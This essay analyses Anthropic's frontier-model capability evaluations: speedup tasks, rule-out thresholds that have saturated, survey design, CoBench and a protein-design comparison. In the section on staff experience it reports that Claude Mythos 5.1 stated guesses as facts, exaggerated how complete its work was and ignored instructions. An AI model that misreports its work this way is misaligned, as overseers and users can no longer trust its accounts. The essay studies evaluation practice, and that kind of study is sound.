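Anthropic uses a 4× speedup as its reference point and estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach it. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3×, which counted as evidence that it could not accelerate AI research. Later models passed 4× easily. A harder version of the task gives the agent code that has already been optimized and a neutral prompt.

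| Model | Original task | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 52× | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67× | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 8.36× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54× | 14.19× |

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 score almost the same on the original task, but Opus 5 scores well ahead on the harder one, so the harder version distinguishes better between recent models. It doesn't work as a rule-out test with the same 4× threshold, because both models exceeded that threshold.

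### Why 69× doesn't mean 17 times the ability

Opus 5's speedup was about 17 times the 4× reference, but this doesn't mean that it is 17 times as good at research as the person who would reach 4×, or that it did 17 times four to eight hours of work.

Speedups multiply, so three changes that each make a program four times as fast together make it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as fast. Opus 5's result could therefore come from a few large improvements, such as using all the processor's cores or replacing a slow piece of code. At high multiples, a large increase in the speedup can also save little extra time. If the original program took 100 minutes, a 4× speedup would save 75 minutes, but going from Opus 4.7's 50.67× to Opus 5's 68.54× would cut the run time by only 31 seconds.

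Anthropic's estimates for the kernel task show how weakly speedup and effort are related:

| Kernel speedup | Estimated human effort |
|---|---|
| 4× | 1 hour |
| 200× | 8 hours |
| 300× | 40 hours |

The same increase in speedup can require very different amounts of effort depending on where it starts. Going from 4× to 200× multiplies the speed by 50 and the effort by eight, while going from 200× to 300× multiplies the speed by only 1.5 but the effort by five.

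The speedup also depends on the starting code. When Mythos 5 started with optimized code, its speedup fell from 69.61× to 8.36×. The gap reflects the easy improvements available in the original program, although the different prompt may have contributed. Anthropic also lists four to eight hours of human effort for a 4× speedup on this harder version. That seems too low, because a person should need longer to make optimized code four times faster than to do the same with slow code.

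The harness can change the multiple too. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 427× in an experimental harness. The newer Opus 4.7 reached 371.75× on the kernel task in Anthropic's standard harness. Both results are above the 40-hour mark, so the difference would not have changed a rule-out decision. But if the threshold had been 400×, a developer could have ruled out the capability because the harness was weaker.

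Even a large, genuine speedup shows ability in only a narrow part of research. The agent gets a clear measurement after each change, and a method that trains a small model faster on CPUs may not help in a large GPU run.

In METR's tests for Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but it was still below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual arguments. METR suspects that feedback is sparser and more expensive in much real AI research than in typical evaluations, and that such research therefore depends more on judgment. It also thinks Anthropic may have trained the model specifically for tasks like the speedrun, which would make the high score weaker evidence of general research ability.

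### How the tasks lost their role

Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the suite's rule-out thresholds by November 2025. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not automate an entry-level researcher's job, partly because none of the 18 heavy users it surveyed thought it could. The company also predicted that models would soon solve all the short, well-defined tasks that human experts can, but still struggle with much longer projects.

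By July 2026, Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic said the suite no longer provided evidence that the model was below its risk threshold, and reported the scores only for comparison with earlier models.

The two remaining failures would be reassuring only if capable models rarely failed those tasks. On the compiler task, Opus 5 passed 80.91% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold. On time-series forecasting, its error was 5.68, and the threshold was below 5.3. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had both met the forecasting threshold, with errors of 4.78 and 4.51. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on AI research overall, so it probably doesn't lack an important research ability that the older Opus 4.7 has. More likely, strong models sometimes fail the forecasting task, which would make it a poor test for ruling out a capability.

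Anthropic then stopped running the automated tasks for at least some models. It skipped them for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 because they no longer had much influence on its decision. In the summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives other grounds for its conclusions about Opus 5.5. It cleared Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by comparing them with Opus 5.5, which had not crossed the threshold.

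### What replaced them

Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with a model. During the weeks before release, researchers and engineers use it for their own projects and look for work that it still can't do. For Mythos 5.1, they found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. This evidence comes from real projects that haven't been scaled down to fit a cap. But outsiders can't easily check it, and people may judge a new model before they have learned to use it well.

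Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how easily such judgments can go wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how 16 employees answered when asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is far from low, they could all have chosen that answer.

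Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers but did not follow up with those who gave the reassuring answer. Four then said the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up on only one kind of answer can bias the result. METR also thought it plausible that the survey's title and framing had nudged people towards answers that understated the model's abilities. It recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

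METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because a model that ran and analyzed all the experiments could greatly accelerate research even if people still chose its direction.

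The second source of evidence is the trend in overall capability. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one index and checks whether new models are improving faster than the earlier trend. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval: 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 showed no further acceleration.

The index depends less on any single task, but it has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Its interval comes from recalculating the score on random subsets of them. This shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters, but it can't reveal a bias they all share, such as tasks that are short and easy to grade. A smooth trend also doesn't show how close models are to replacing researchers.

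The third source is Anthropic's internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. These measures track something close to the risk itself, but most of the figures are secret and some appear only after a delay. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before that the risk was low, because its most concrete tasks had saturated and there were early signs of possible acceleration.

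It is also easy to confuse faster individual work with faster research. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. Even if they were right, the two figures could be compatible. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, and AI makes the other half four times as fast. The whole project then becomes:

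1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6 times as fast

A task with very short training runs mostly measures the half that AI has accelerated.

Anthropic also built a test, CoBench, from problems its engineers had already solved. The model receives the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they were at the time, and must find the cause of the problem. Another model compares the first model's answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test that appears to be CoBench.

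This is rule-out reasoning again, with a harder and more realistic task. The 29-point gap is good evidence if 85% is the least a capable model would score, but that threshold is Anthropic's own judgment. A token limit could also lower the score. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations within the same token budget, but doubts that this affected its score much. CoBench tests only diagnosis, so a model that did well might still be poor at choosing a research direction.

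### Two similar models on a longer project

Anthropic's biology tests show how a bounded task can miss a difference that matters in a longer project. The company uses them to assess whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Two of the tests, made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, measure general skill at predicting and designing biological sequences.

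In the first test, models analyze measurements of RNA sequences, predict the results for other sequences and design new ones. They have two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens. In the second, they have 24 hours and an H100 to predict which modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran each model eight times on each version of the tests.

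On the RNA test, Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at designing sequences, and its median prediction score was higher. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 on every version of the virus-shell test. These results alone would suggest that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, or slightly more so.

A longer version of the RNA test gave a different result. The models received eight graded reports from earlier attempts and had 24 hours and two million tokens to improve on them. Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one. The differences were small, but they are consistent with Opus 5 being weaker at building on earlier work.

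The largest difference appeared when Anthropic gave the models a complete protein-design project. Each agent had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out the work. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to a protein involved in regulating muscle, but not to a nearly identical one.

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | All 30 designs, ranked and checked by the agent |
| Opus 5, first run | 17 unranked designs, after giving up on avoiding the similar protein |
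| Opus 5, second run | No designs, and no activity in the last 8 hours |

Opus 5 repeatedly built elaborate programs to check its work and spent hours debugging them before it had any results to check. A short test with a clear score makes this less likely, because the agent can quickly see whether its answers are improving.

Anthropic used this comparison as part of its case that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in biology and did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three runs. If the models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. The two Opus 5 runs also used an early version of the model, at different reasoning settings, so the released version might have behaved differently.

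It is also unclear how reassuring these failures should be. If Opus 5 knew how to design the proteins but wasted its time checking, a better harness or an experienced user might have prevented the failure. A capable model could then fail this test fairly often, as in the example where a failure left a 10% chance of danger. However, a model that needs an expert to keep it on track cannot yet replace that expert.

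Later results for Mythos 5.1, based on more than three runs, support the broader contrast. The model beat the 90th-percentile human score on RNA prediction, but experts who worked with it still found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgment poor. There were only a few experts, and they judged different work from the automated test, so their findings don't confirm that Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5.

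Repeating the protein-design project four times each with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 would test that directly. If the models were equally capable and four of the eight runs succeeded, all four successes would be Mythos 5's only once in 70 times. The eight runs would cost at most $80,000.
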